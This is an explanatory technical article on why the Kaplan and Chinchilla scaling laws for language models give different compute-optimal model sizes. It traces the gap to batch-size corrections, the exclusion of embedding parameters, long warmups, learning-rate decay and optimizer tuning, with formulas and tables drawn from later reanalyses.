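# Why the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws disagreed about compute-optimal model size

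## The two scaling laws and the size of the gap

A scaling law for language models is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates how well a model predicts text to its size, the amount of text it trains on and the computing power used. A large training run costs too much to repeat, so AI developers plan it by training many small models, fitting a curve to the results and extending that curve to their full budget.

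Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that most of any increase in computing power should go into a bigger model and only a little into more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Their law is usually called Chinchilla, after the model DeepMind built to test it. At the computing budget used to train Chinchilla, the model sizes recommended by the two laws differ more than tenfold.

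### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word; the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used has about 1.4 tokens per word. The model has N parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Training runs the model on D tokens of text, one batch at a time, and changes the parameters slightly after each batch to raise the probabilities of the tokens that came next.

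The loss is the score that training is designed to lower. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, and researchers average it over a large sample of text. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent for the correct token, and a loss of 2 to about 14 percent. No model can reach zero, because text cannot be fully predicted from what came before. The irreducible loss, E, is the part that would remain with any number of parameters and any amount of data.

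Both teams described their results with power laws, relations of the form $y = kx^b$. Multiplying x by ten multiplies y by $10^b$, whatever the starting point, and on logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line with slope b. Kaplan and colleagues found that with plentiful data the loss falls as $N^{-0.076}$, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling N lowers the loss by about 5 percent.

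The cost of training follows from simple counting. To produce a prediction, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Once a developer has fixed C, the product of N and D is fixed too, and doubling the model means halving the text. A very small model lacks the capacity to use all the text it gets, while a very large one has to stop after too little. The loss is lowest somewhere in between, and that split is the compute-optimal one.

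The dispute is about how the optimal split between model size and training tokens changes as compute budgets grow. If the compute-optimal model size scales as $N^* \propto C^a$, where $a$ is the allocation exponent, then $C \approx 6ND$ implies that the optimal token count scales as $D^* \propto C^{1-a}$ and tokens per parameter as $C^{1-2a}$. This ratio is constant when $a = 0.5$, but falls by nearly a factor of three for each tenfold increase in compute when $a = 0.73$.

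### Kaplan's study: 0.88, corrected to 0.73

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the neural-network design behind most modern language models, in sizes from 768 non-embedding parameters to 1.5 billion. This count excludes the weights that turn tokens and their positions into vectors, because the trends looked cleaner without them. The training text was WebText2, about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

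Most runs used the same batch size, 2¹⁹ tokens (about half a million), and the same learning-rate schedule. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, rose for 3,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to zero at step 250,000, so a full run covered about 131 billion tokens. To find the best model for a smaller compute budget, the team reused these runs instead of training new models. They compared every model's loss at the point in its run where it had used that much compute, and chose the model with the lowest loss.

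The raw result was steep. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, restate it as

$$N^* = 1.6 \times 10^{9} \left(\frac{C}{8.64 \times 10^{19}}\right)^{0.88}$$

The number under C is one petaflop/s-day, the work that a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second gets through in a day.

Kaplan and colleagues did not recommend 0.88, because they knew that the fixed batch distorted it. Up to a certain critical batch size, a bigger batch costs almost no extra compute; beyond it, a growing share of the work is wasted. The critical size is small when the loss is high and roughly doubles for every 13 percent drop in loss. Half a million tokens was thus far too large a batch for models with a high loss, and much less wasteful for the better ones. The team estimated how much compute each result would have taken with a very small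 batch:

$$C_{\min} = \frac{C}{1 + B/B_{\text{crit}}(L)}$$

Here B is the batch actually used and $B_{\text{crit}}(L)$ the critical size at loss L. With their fitted constants, a point at a loss of 6 has its compute divided by about 14, and a point at a loss of 3 by only about 1.5. The correction moves the cheap end of the curve a long way to the left and the expensive end hardly at all, which flattens the slope. The adjusted law is

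$$N^* = 1.3 \times 10^{9} \left(\frac{C_{\min}}{8.64 \times 10^{19}}\right)^{0.73}$$

Kaplan et al. also calculated the exponent from their fitted learning curves and got 0.71. This was close enough to their other estimate to look like confirmation, but it relied on the same training runs and batch correction. They wrote in their discussion that "Big models may be more important than big data."

### Hoffmann's study: three routes to about one half

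Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from about 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models in their analysis had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. Hoffmann's parameter counts also included embeddings, so the two exponents describe slightly different quantities. For that reason, *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives them separate symbols. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to Kaplan's use of one learning rate schedule for every training length.

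They estimated the exponent in three ways.

For its training-curve envelope method, the Chinchilla paper trained each model size four times, decaying the learning rate over four different lengths that spanned a factor of 16. It plotted loss against compute for every run and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute budgets. A power law fitted to the model sizes of those runs gave an exponent of a = 0.50 for optimal model size as a function of compute.

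**IsoFLOP curves.** They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, setting the token counts so that every model used the same compute. Plotting final loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve for each budget. They fitted a parabola to each curve and took the model size at its minimum as the best for that budget. A power law fitted to the nine minima gave an exponent of a = 0.49. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) explains that a parabola approximates the true curve only near the minimum and can bias the result.

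**A parametric fit.** The third method describes all the final losses at once with a single formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The second term is the penalty for having a finite model and the third is the penalty for finite training. (B is now a fitted constant and no longer the batch size.) The allocation exponent follows with a little calculus. Put $D = C/6N$ into the formula, differentiate with respect to N and set the result to zero. The condition for the best split is

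$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

In words, one percent more parameters must lower the loss by as much as one percent more data would. Solving for N gives

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}} \left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

If β is larger than α, the data penalty shrinks faster than the model penalty. Less of each increase in compute then has to go to data, so a is above one half. For a to reach 0.73, β would have to be about 2.7 times α. Hoffmann and colleagues found α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28, and reported a = 0.46.

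### The refit of the third method

The estimate of 0.46 was lower than the other two, and its reported interval, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow and did not contain the estimate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, re-examined the result in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have Hoffmann's numbers, so they reconstructed the data from the published scatter plot, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. This gave them 240 usable points after they excluded five outliers with very little data per parameter.

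They fitted the same formula to these points and got α = 0.348, β = 0.366 and E = 1.82, which gives a = 0.513 with a standard error of about 0.02. They estimated that an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original fit went wrong because Hoffmann's team had averaged the error over data points instead of summing it, which made the values small enough to meet the fitting program's stopping criterion too early. One of the lead authors confirmed this. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the printed paper made the published formula fit even worse.

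Data reconstructed from dot colours is somewhat noisy, but the refit also removed a contradiction inside the Chinchilla paper. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20, the ratio the first two methods supported. The new constants also give about 20, and all three methods now put the exponent a between 0.49 and 0.51.

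*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) used the published dimensions of 50 models to recompute the model sizes in the Chinchilla fit. Every recomputed size differed from the reported one, by at most 15.2 percent. Refitting with the recomputed sizes did not significantly change any of the five constants, and the compute-optimal ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

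### What the gap means in practice

If a developer gets ten times more compute, then under Kaplan's adjusted rule the model should grow by a factor of $10^{0.73}$, about 5.4, and the data by $10^{0.27}$, about 1.9. Under the Chinchilla rule, each should grow by $10^{0.5}$, about 3.2. The difference compounds as compute grows. With a thousand times more compute, the model should be 155 times larger and the data 6.5 times larger under the Kaplan rule, while both should be 32 times larger under the Chinchilla rule.

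Chinchilla's budget, 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs, is about 6,800 petaflop/s-days. Raising 6,800 to the power 0.73 gives roughly 630, and multiplying by 1.3 billion gives a model of about 816 billion parameters. Dividing the budget by six times the parameter count leaves only 120 billion training tokens.

| Rule, at 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, raw (a = 0.88) | 3.8 trillion | 26 billion | 0.007 |
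| Kaplan, adjusted (a = 0.73) | 816 billion | 120 billion | 0.15 |
| Chinchilla formula, refitted (a = 0.51) | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |
| Chinchilla as DeepMind trained it | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The second row is a little unfair to Kaplan and colleagues because it treats the whole budget as batch-corrected compute. They advised training at the critical batch size, which uses twice the minimum compute. With that adjustment, their rule gives a model of about 490 billion parameters, still seven times Chinchilla's size, trained on about 200 billion tokens.

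The two laws hardly conflict at small budgets. Kaplan's adjusted law and a flat 20 tokens per parameter cross near 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, where both give a model of about 340 million parameters, well inside the range that Kaplan's team trained. The disagreement comes from extending Kaplan's slope over four more orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their law for loss against compute must eventually predict a lower loss than their law for loss against data would allow, because the data was supposed to grow so slowly. They estimated that this would happen at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their laws to fail there or earlier. Chinchilla's budget is just below that figure.

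### From GPT-3 to Chinchilla

Developers broadly followed the 2020 advice, which, according to Porian and colleagues, influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) also trained on 300 billion tokens, while Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) trained on 270 billion. From GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG, model size roughly tripled and the amount of training data fell slightly, so tokens per parameter dropped from 1.7 to 0.5.

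DeepMind tested its predictions using Gopher's training budget, which Hoffmann and colleagues count as 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs. Their three methods put the best model size for that budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It was a quarter of Gopher's size, so it took less compute to run, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0 and did better in 51 of the subjects. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and knowledge tasks, it scored 65.1 percent against 54.4.

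Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than size and amount of training text. It used a slightly different tokenizer and a newer version of the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters. Because it trained on over four times as much text, its training data was also more likely to include some of the test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench than on plain text prediction. Neither these changes nor the possible overlap with test passages seems large enough to explain why a model a quarter of the size did so much better. The two runs show that Gopher was much too big for its budget, but they cannot determine the exponent precisely. A rule with a at 0.45 or 0.55 could have passed the same test. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the best model size fell slightly below a straight line at their highest budgets, and warned that their own rule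 might still overestimate how large the largest models should be.

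## Counting parameters in small models

Kaplan's team left embedding parameters out of its counts, while Hoffmann's team included them. This choice hardly changes the size of a model with billions of parameters, but it changes the size of the smallest models in Kaplan's study more than tenfold. That explains much of the gap between the exponents the two teams found for how optimal model size grows with compute, 0.73 and 0.50.

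### Why Kaplan left out the embeddings

A transformer stores one vector for each item in its vocabulary. Each vector has length d, the model's width, and the table of vectors is called the embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of l layers, which together hold about $12ld^2$ parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of very different shapes, up to 207 layers deep, almost to convergence, and plotted loss against parameter count. When they counted the embedding parameters, models with different numbers of layers followed different curves. When they left them out, the curves merged into one, except for models with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions. A shallow model has to be wider than a deep one to have the same number of parameters in its layers, so its embedding is larger, and the extra embedding parameters did not seem to reduce the loss. The team suggested that the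 embedding could be shrunk without hurting performance.

Leaving out the embedding was reasonable for comparing fully trained models, but it causes trouble because the embedding and the layers grow at different rates. The embedding grows in proportion to the model's width, d, while the layers grow roughly as d³ if depth increases with width. In one of Kaplan's small models, with two layers and a width of 128, the layers have 0.39 million parameters and the token and position embeddings have 6.6 million. In a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the layers have 1.5 billion and the embeddings have 82 million.

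### Looking up a vector and scoring a vocabulary

Discussions of "embedding parameters" often conflate two parts of the model that grow with the vocabulary, the input embedding and the output head. The input embedding copies the row for the current token, which takes almost no arithmetic. The output head turns the final vector into a score for every vocabulary item, which takes a full matrix multiplication for each token. Kaplan's table of operations lists 4d operations per token for the embedding, where d is the model's width, and 2d times the vocabulary size for the head, about 25,000 times as many.

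Kaplan's models used the same matrix for the embedding and the output head. The table therefore lists compute but no parameters for the head, and its total excludes both the embedding's parameters and the head's compute. Porian and colleagues suggest that Kaplan may have left out the head's compute because the matrix was shared.

When the input embedding and output layer share one vocabulary-sized matrix, the total parameter count, excluding position vectors, equals the number of weights used in multiplications. With separate matrices, the total is larger because the model stores both but multiplies by only one.

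Porian and colleagues used separate matrices for the embedding and the output head, and counted the layers and the head but not the embedding. Hoffmann and colleagues counted all parameters. In their detailed compute calculation, they counted the embedding lookup as a full matrix multiplication, in addition to the head, and noted that the contribution is small in large models.

Porian's list of models, whose vocabulary is close to Kaplan's in size, gives the effect of dropping the head:

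| Layers | Width | Parameters with head | Without head | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96 | 5.17 million | 0.33 million | 93.5% |
| 6 | 224 | 15.6 million | 4.3 million | 72.4% |
| 10 | 384 | 37.1 million | 17.7 million | 52.2% |
| 15 | 640 | 108.5 million | 76.2 million | 29.7% |
| 30 | 1,504 | 901.7 million | 825.9 million | 8.4% |

From the top row to the bottom row, model size grows 174-fold with the head and about 2,500-fold without it. Suppose the true rule is 20 tokens per parameter, including the head, which makes the true exponent 0.5. Data then also grows 174-fold. Someone who leaves out the head will find from the same two runs that size grew 2,500-fold and compute grew 435,000-fold, and will calculate an exponent of 0.60.

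Besides this relabelling, leaving out the head understates the compute that small models use. When models are compared at equal recorded compute, a small model therefore gets more text than it would at equal actual compute, so the apparent best size is too small when compute is low. The error becomes negligible when compute is high. Both effects steepen the fitted line of optimal model size against compute, and when Porian and colleagues counted the head, their measured exponent fell from about 0.85 to 0.70.

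### Pearce and Song's derivation

Pearce and Song used only published information to work out how large the distortion should be. They assumed Hoffmann's loss formula was correct and calculated the exponent it would give under Kaplan's way of counting.

They first needed a link between the two counts. If the ratio of width to depth, r = d/l, stays fixed, the layers hold $N = 12ld^2 = (12/r)d^3$ parameters, so the width is proportional to the cube root of N. The embedding holds d parameters for each of the v vocabulary items. The total is therefore

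$$N_{\text{total}} = N + \omega N^{1/3}, \qquad \omega = v\left(\frac{r}{12}\right)^{1/3}$$

where N means non-embedding parameters, as in Kaplan's study. To check this form, Pearce and Song fitted it to Hoffmann's list of models and left the power free. It came out at 0.34, very close to one third, with ω ≈ 47,491. For a vocabulary of 32,000 that implies a model about 39 times as wide as it is deep, in line with the proportions that worked well in Kaplan's experiments.

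The next step is to put this total into the Chinchilla loss. Let C = 6ND be the non-embedding compute. Then

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N + \omega N^{1/3})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(C/6N)^{\beta}}$$

Only the model term changes. The number of training tokens is the same however one counts parameters.

Minimizing this loss at fixed C, as before, gives the condition for the best model size:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N_{\text{total}}^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{N + \frac{1}{3}\omega N^{1/3}}{N + \omega N^{1/3}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

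This is Hoffmann's condition with one extra factor on the left. The factor is the percentage by which the total parameter count grows when the number of parameters in the layers grows by one percent. It is close to 1 in a large model, where nearly all the parameters are in the layers, and close to 1/3 in a tiny one, where nearly all are in the embedding.

Because the factor depends on N, the best model size is no longer a power of compute. On logarithmic axes it follows a curve, and the most one can give is its slope at a particular size. Pearce and Song call this local exponent g:

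$$\frac{1}{g} = 1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\frac{N^{2/3} + \omega/9}{N^{2/3} + \omega/3} + \frac{\alpha+1}{\beta}\,\frac{N^{2/3} + \omega/3}{N^{2/3} + \omega}$$

With the constants from Besiroglu's refit (α = 0.348, β = 0.366), the formula gives these values:

| Non-embedding parameters | Embedding share of the total | Local exponent g |
|---|---|---|
| Small-model limit | nearly 100% | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 |
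| 2 million | 75% | 0.98 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| Large-model limit | nearly 0% | 0.51 |

The exponent peaks at intermediate sizes because of the extra factor. As this factor rises from 1/3 towards 1, each 1% increase in layer parameters raises the total by a larger percentage than the last. This partly offsets the diminishing returns to size, so the best N grows almost in proportion to compute. The peak is near 2 million parameters, somewhat below the size of about 10 million at which the layers and the embedding have equal numbers of parameters.

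The sizes of Kaplan's models span the hump. A straight line between the two ends of their range has a slope of about 0.75. If the range had started at 10 million parameters, the slope would have been about 0.62. The counting rule and the small models are therefore one cause, because either alone would have distorted the slope much less.

### The simulated Kaplan study

Kaplan's team fitted a line to many model sizes at once, so reading one value of g off the curve would not reproduce their method. Pearce and Song therefore used the modified loss formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 model sizes, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion. They picked the model with the lowest loss at each level of compute and fitted a power law to the selected models.

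The exponent was 0.78 with Besiroglu's constants and 0.74 with Hoffmann's original ones. Counting all parameters instead gives 0.51 and 0.46. The first two exponents should be compared with Kaplan's batch-adjusted 0.73, because the simulated curves include no penalty for an oversized batch. The curves also include no warmup, so the simulation could not have produced Kaplan's raw 0.88.

The match with 0.73 is good, but the second decimal place shouldn't carry much weight. Changing the set of constants already moves the answer by 0.04, and the derivation rests on several approximations:

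- It extends Hoffmann's loss formula far below the data behind it. Hoffmann's smallest listed model has 44 million parameters in total, and the smallest simulated one has about 0.44 million.
- It keeps the proportions of the model fixed. Below roughly 18,000 non-embedding parameters, a model 39 times as wide as it is deep would have less than one layer.
- It takes ω from Hoffmann's vocabulary. Kaplan's larger vocabulary and learned position vectors would raise ω to about 77,000, which moves the point where layers and embedding are equal from 10 million to about 21 million parameters.
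- It uses C = 6ND for both counts, and so ignores the cost of comparing tokens with one another in the attention layers.

None of these would remove the bend, though they could shift it or change its height.

A more basic assumption is that embedding parameters lower the loss just as other parameters do. Kaplan's comparison of shallow and deep models suggested that they do not. Pearce and Song defend the assumption by citing evidence that embeddings capture meaning, such as relations between words and the locations of places, and see no reason to leave them out. The assumption can be tested, because if the loss depended only on the layers, Hoffmann's formula would hold with Kaplan's N, and Kaplan's count would give an exponent near one half at every size, without distortion in small models.

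### Counting the same runs in different ways

Pearce and Song ran this test at a very small scale. They trained five models with 0.8, 1.6, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6 million total parameters on BookCorpus, using a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The three smaller models trained on 262 million tokens and the two larger ones on 524 million. Each used the best of four learning rates, held constant throughout training. Fitting the best model at each level of compute gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted total parameters and total compute, and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings from both. The fits were otherwise identical. In a second experiment, changing the learning rate schedule affected the exponent much less.

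The result is evidence against the idea that only the layers matter, but the models are unusual. With that vocabulary, a model with 0.8 million parameters can have a width of at most about 16, so almost all of its parameters are in the embedding. The models also had a context length of only 16 tokens, compared with 1,024 in Kaplan's study, though Pearce and Song report that context length did not seem to affect the exponents. Five sizes within a factor of six are still a narrow range for estimating a slope, and Porian's experiments used about a thousand times as much compute.

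*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) also reproduced the Kaplan–Chinchilla difference by counting parameters with and without the embeddings. Its transformers had only two layers and a context of 100 tokens, so the effect does not require deep models or long contexts.

*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) separates the effect of the head from that of the embedding in a larger test. Its models are networks whose units pass on all-or-nothing pulses, built on a recurrent design called RWKV instead of a transformer. They had 58 million to 1.04 billion parameters, of which the separate embedding and head matrices made up 15 to 67 percent. Saunders, Ren and He fitted IsoFLOP curves to the same runs under three definitions of size, and the exponent was 0.75 for the layers alone, 0.62 with the head added,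 and 0.56 with the embedding added as well.

The head seems to matter more here than the embedding because it was added first, when the count was smaller. The two matrices are equally large. Saunders and colleagues had only four compute budgets, and leaving out one at a time gave values from 0.53 to 0.62 for the last figure. Their best models also used fewer than 6 tokens per parameter, far below Chinchilla's 20. The study is therefore weak evidence for any particular exponent, but it is much stronger evidence that counting alone can move the exponent across most of the gap, since the three fits share the same runs.

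Some researchers now correct older scaling results that left out embedding parameters. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) takes an earlier team's scaling laws for images and video, converts both model size and compute to include them using Pearce and Song's relation, and refits the exponents.

### Which counting errors change the exponent

Not every miscount has this effect. Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately distorted the parameter counts in the Chinchilla data and refitted the loss formula after each change.

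One set of trials multiplied every parameter count by the same constant, from a thousandth to a thousand. α hardly changed, except at the two smallest constants, where the fit broke down. If every recorded size is c times the true one, multiplying the constant A by $c^{\alpha}$ restores the original curve. On logarithmic axes, every point moves sideways by the same distance, so the slope doesn't change. The recommended number of tokens per parameter changes, but it still doesn't vary with the compute budget.

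The errors of up to 15.2 percent in Hoffmann's reported model sizes had little effect because they were broadly similar in proportion for small and large models. The attention compute missing from 6ND matters fairly little for the same reason. In Porian's models it would add between 10 and 21 percent at every size, with no steady trend from small to large, and including it gave similar exponents.

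Adding or subtracting a constant, by contrast, changes the parameter counts of small models proportionally more than those of large ones. Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted between 4 and 40 million parameters, and the smallest model had 42 million. Subtracting 40 million removes about 95 percent of that model's count but only about a quarter of one percent of the count for a model with 16 billion. The same fall in loss then covers a wider range of recorded sizes on a logarithmic scale, so the loss seems to improve more slowly with size and the estimate of α is too low.

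If the recorded size is N + c, a one percent increase in N raises it by N/(N + c) percent. When c is negative, this is more than one percent, and the excess is largest in small models. The fit uses a single α for a slope that varies with model size, and a negative c lowers the fitted value. Across the trials, α ranged from 0.199 with the largest subtraction to 0.481 with the largest addition, while β showed no systematic trend. With β held at 0.366, those two values of α correspond to allocation exponents of about 0.65 and 0.43.

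A real embedding grows with the width of the model rather than staying constant. For very small models, a closer match is another distortion that Schaeffer et al. tested, in which they raised every parameter count to a power s and found that the fitted α became α/s. When the embedding makes up nearly all of a model, the total parameter count is proportional to the cube root of the number of parameters in its layers, so counting only the layers' parameters amounts to setting s = 3. Replacing α by α/3 in $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ gives 0.76, the small-model limit in Pearce and Song's derivation.

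## Warmup, learning rate decay and optimizer tuning

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the gap partly on Kaplan's learning rate schedule, which decayed over about 131 billion tokens even when the loss was measured much earlier. They argued that a model stopped at 5 billion tokens on this schedule still has a high learning rate, so its loss is higher than if the schedule had ended there. Kaplan's method therefore made short training look worse than it is, which they argued contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

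Hoffmann et al. had good evidence that a mismatched learning rate schedule raises the loss. They trained models with cosine schedules 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 5 times as long as the run, and the loss got clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25 percent longer than the run. But they did not show that this changes the exponent relating optimal model size to compute, and it need not. If the mismatch raises the loss of every model at a given compute budget by the same amount, the IsoFLOP curve moves up and its lowest point stays at the same model size.

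The models Kaplan compared probably all trained with almost no learning rate decay. Working at roughly Kaplan's scale, Porian and colleagues never found a compute-optimal run longer than 10 billion tokens. Over that length, a cosine schedule set for 131 billion tokens lowers the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent.

### Porian's stepwise experiment

Porian's team reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed the suspected faults one at a time to see which ones changed the exponent. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters counting the output head, on two datasets. OpenWebText2 resembles Kaplan's training text, and RefinedWeb, a much larger filtered web crawl, resembles about half of Hoffmann's. They used twelve compute budgets, each double the last, from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. For each budget they drew an IsoFLOP curve by interpolating smoothly between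 the points, where Hoffmann had fitted a parabola, and then they fitted a power law to the curves' minima.

| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb (95% interval) | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Optimal tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output head counted | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
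| Cosine decay matched to each run | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned by model size, no decay | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

Porian's team dropped the decay again before tuning the optimizer for the last row. The effect of tuning is therefore best measured against the third row, where the learning rate also hardly decayed, rather than the row just above. On RefinedWeb, that effect is 0.105, about the same as the effect of the warmup.

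Kaplan's raw data is not public, so other researchers now use these runs in its place. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, uses 238 data points from the long-warmup runs.

### A warmup longer than the whole run

Developers warm up the learning rate, starting low, because large early steps can make training unstable. Kaplan's 3,000-step warmup took 1.57 billion tokens, which was a small part of a full run but not of the much shorter training lengths his team also compared.

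A model with 5 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, needs about 103 million tokens. The warmup is about 15 times as long as this run, which would end after roughly 200 steps with the learning rate still below 7 percent of its peak. The learning rates over those 200 steps add up to the equivalent of between six and seven steps at the peak rate. On this schedule, any model with fewer than about 79 million parameters would finish training on its 20 tokens per parameter before the warmup ended.

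Kaplan and colleagues tested various learning rate schedules on a model with 3 million parameters and called the choice "mostly irrelevant", provided that the summed learning rate was large enough and the schedule included a warmup and a final decay. In the short runs of small models, the summed learning rate was far too small.

The long warmup steepens the exponent because it favours small models at low compute budgets. At a fixed budget, halving the model doubles the number of steps, and during a linear warmup doubling the steps quadruples the summed learning rate. The smaller model reaches a lower loss because it gets further through the warmup, even where a larger one would otherwise have made better use of the compute. The apparent optimum at low budgets therefore has too few parameters and too many tokens. The distortion fades at high budgets, where warmup is a smaller share of training.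 For example, a 901-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter trains on 18 billion tokens, and the warmup takes up 9 percent of them.

A line fitted through these optima is too steep because it starts too low and ends in about the right place. Over Porian's roughly 2,000-fold range of compute, an error of a little over a factor of two in model size at the low-compute end is enough to account for the whole drop in the exponent from 0.706 to 0.602.

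Kaplan's own results show signs of the problem. His team found that the optimal number of steps hardly grows with compute, scaling only as compute to the power of 0.03. Porian and colleagues point out that many of the optimal step counts in Kaplan's plot are near or below 3,000.

They fixed this by warming up each model for as many tokens as it has parameters. The optimal run was then always at least five times as long as the warmup. The exact warmup length seems to matter little. For a 108-million-parameter model trained on 2.1 billion tokens, warmups from a quarter to eight times the length this rule sets gave losses between 3.528 and 3.546. Only the longest warmup they tried, at sixteen times that length, did noticeably worse, with a loss of 3.586.

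### Too few steps, and a noisy optimizer

Even with a short warmup, the 5-million-parameter model has only about 200 steps if each step uses half a million tokens. A large batch makes each step more accurate, but it cannot make up for having so few. The bias is in the same direction as before, because at low budgets a smaller model gets more steps and beats a larger one that would have won with a smaller batch.

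Kaplan's team corrected for the oversized batch afterwards with a formula, which brought 0.88 down to 0.73. Porian's team instead searched for good settings. They varied batch size, learning rate and the optimizer setting β₂ on models from 5 million to 108 million parameters, with a further check at 220 million, training each for 20 tokens per parameter. The search took 642 runs. They then fitted power laws to the best batch sizes and learning rates and used these to set the values for all 16 models. The step counts in the table assume 20 tokens per parameter.

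| Parameters | Steps at Kaplan's batch | Tuned batch, tokens | Steps at tuned batch | Tuned learning rate | β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 200 | 41,000 | 2,500 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 37 million | 1,400 | 164,000 | 4,500 | 0.0068 | 0.99 |
| 220 million | 8,400 | 524,000 | 8,400 | 0.0038 | 0.95 |
| 901 million | 34,400 | 1,311,000 | 13,800 | 0.0024 | 0.95 |

Before tuning, every model used a learning rate of 0.003 and a β₂ of 0.95, and the smallest models needed the biggest changes from these values. To test the extrapolation, Porian's team trained the largest model with twelve other combinations of batch size and learning rate, and none did better than the predicted combination.

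The setting β₂ belongs to AdamW, the optimizer used in these experiments. AdamW scales the step for each parameter by dividing by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. (The gradient is the estimate, from one batch, of how the loss changes with the parameter.) With $g_t$ for the gradient at step t, the average is

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

A β₂ of 0.95 averages over roughly the last 20 steps, 0.99 over the last 100, and 0.999 over the last 1,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and an average of only 20 noisy values is still noisy, so the step sizes fluctuate. A higher β₂ steadies them by averaging over more steps. When Porian's team used only a β₂ of 0.95, the best batch size for small models stopped shrinking and no longer followed the clean trend.

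Later work supports using a larger β₂ for smaller batches. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) reaches this conclusion through a convergence analysis, and a test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shows the same pattern. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) recommends choosing β₂ so that a gradient's contribution to the average halves after a fixed number of tokens, whatever the batch size. If β₂ is 0.95 at Kaplan's batch size, this rule gives about 0.996 at the batch of 41,000 tokens that Porian's team used for their smallest model. They chose 0.99 from a grid of three values, so their increase was in the right direction but perhaps slightly too small.

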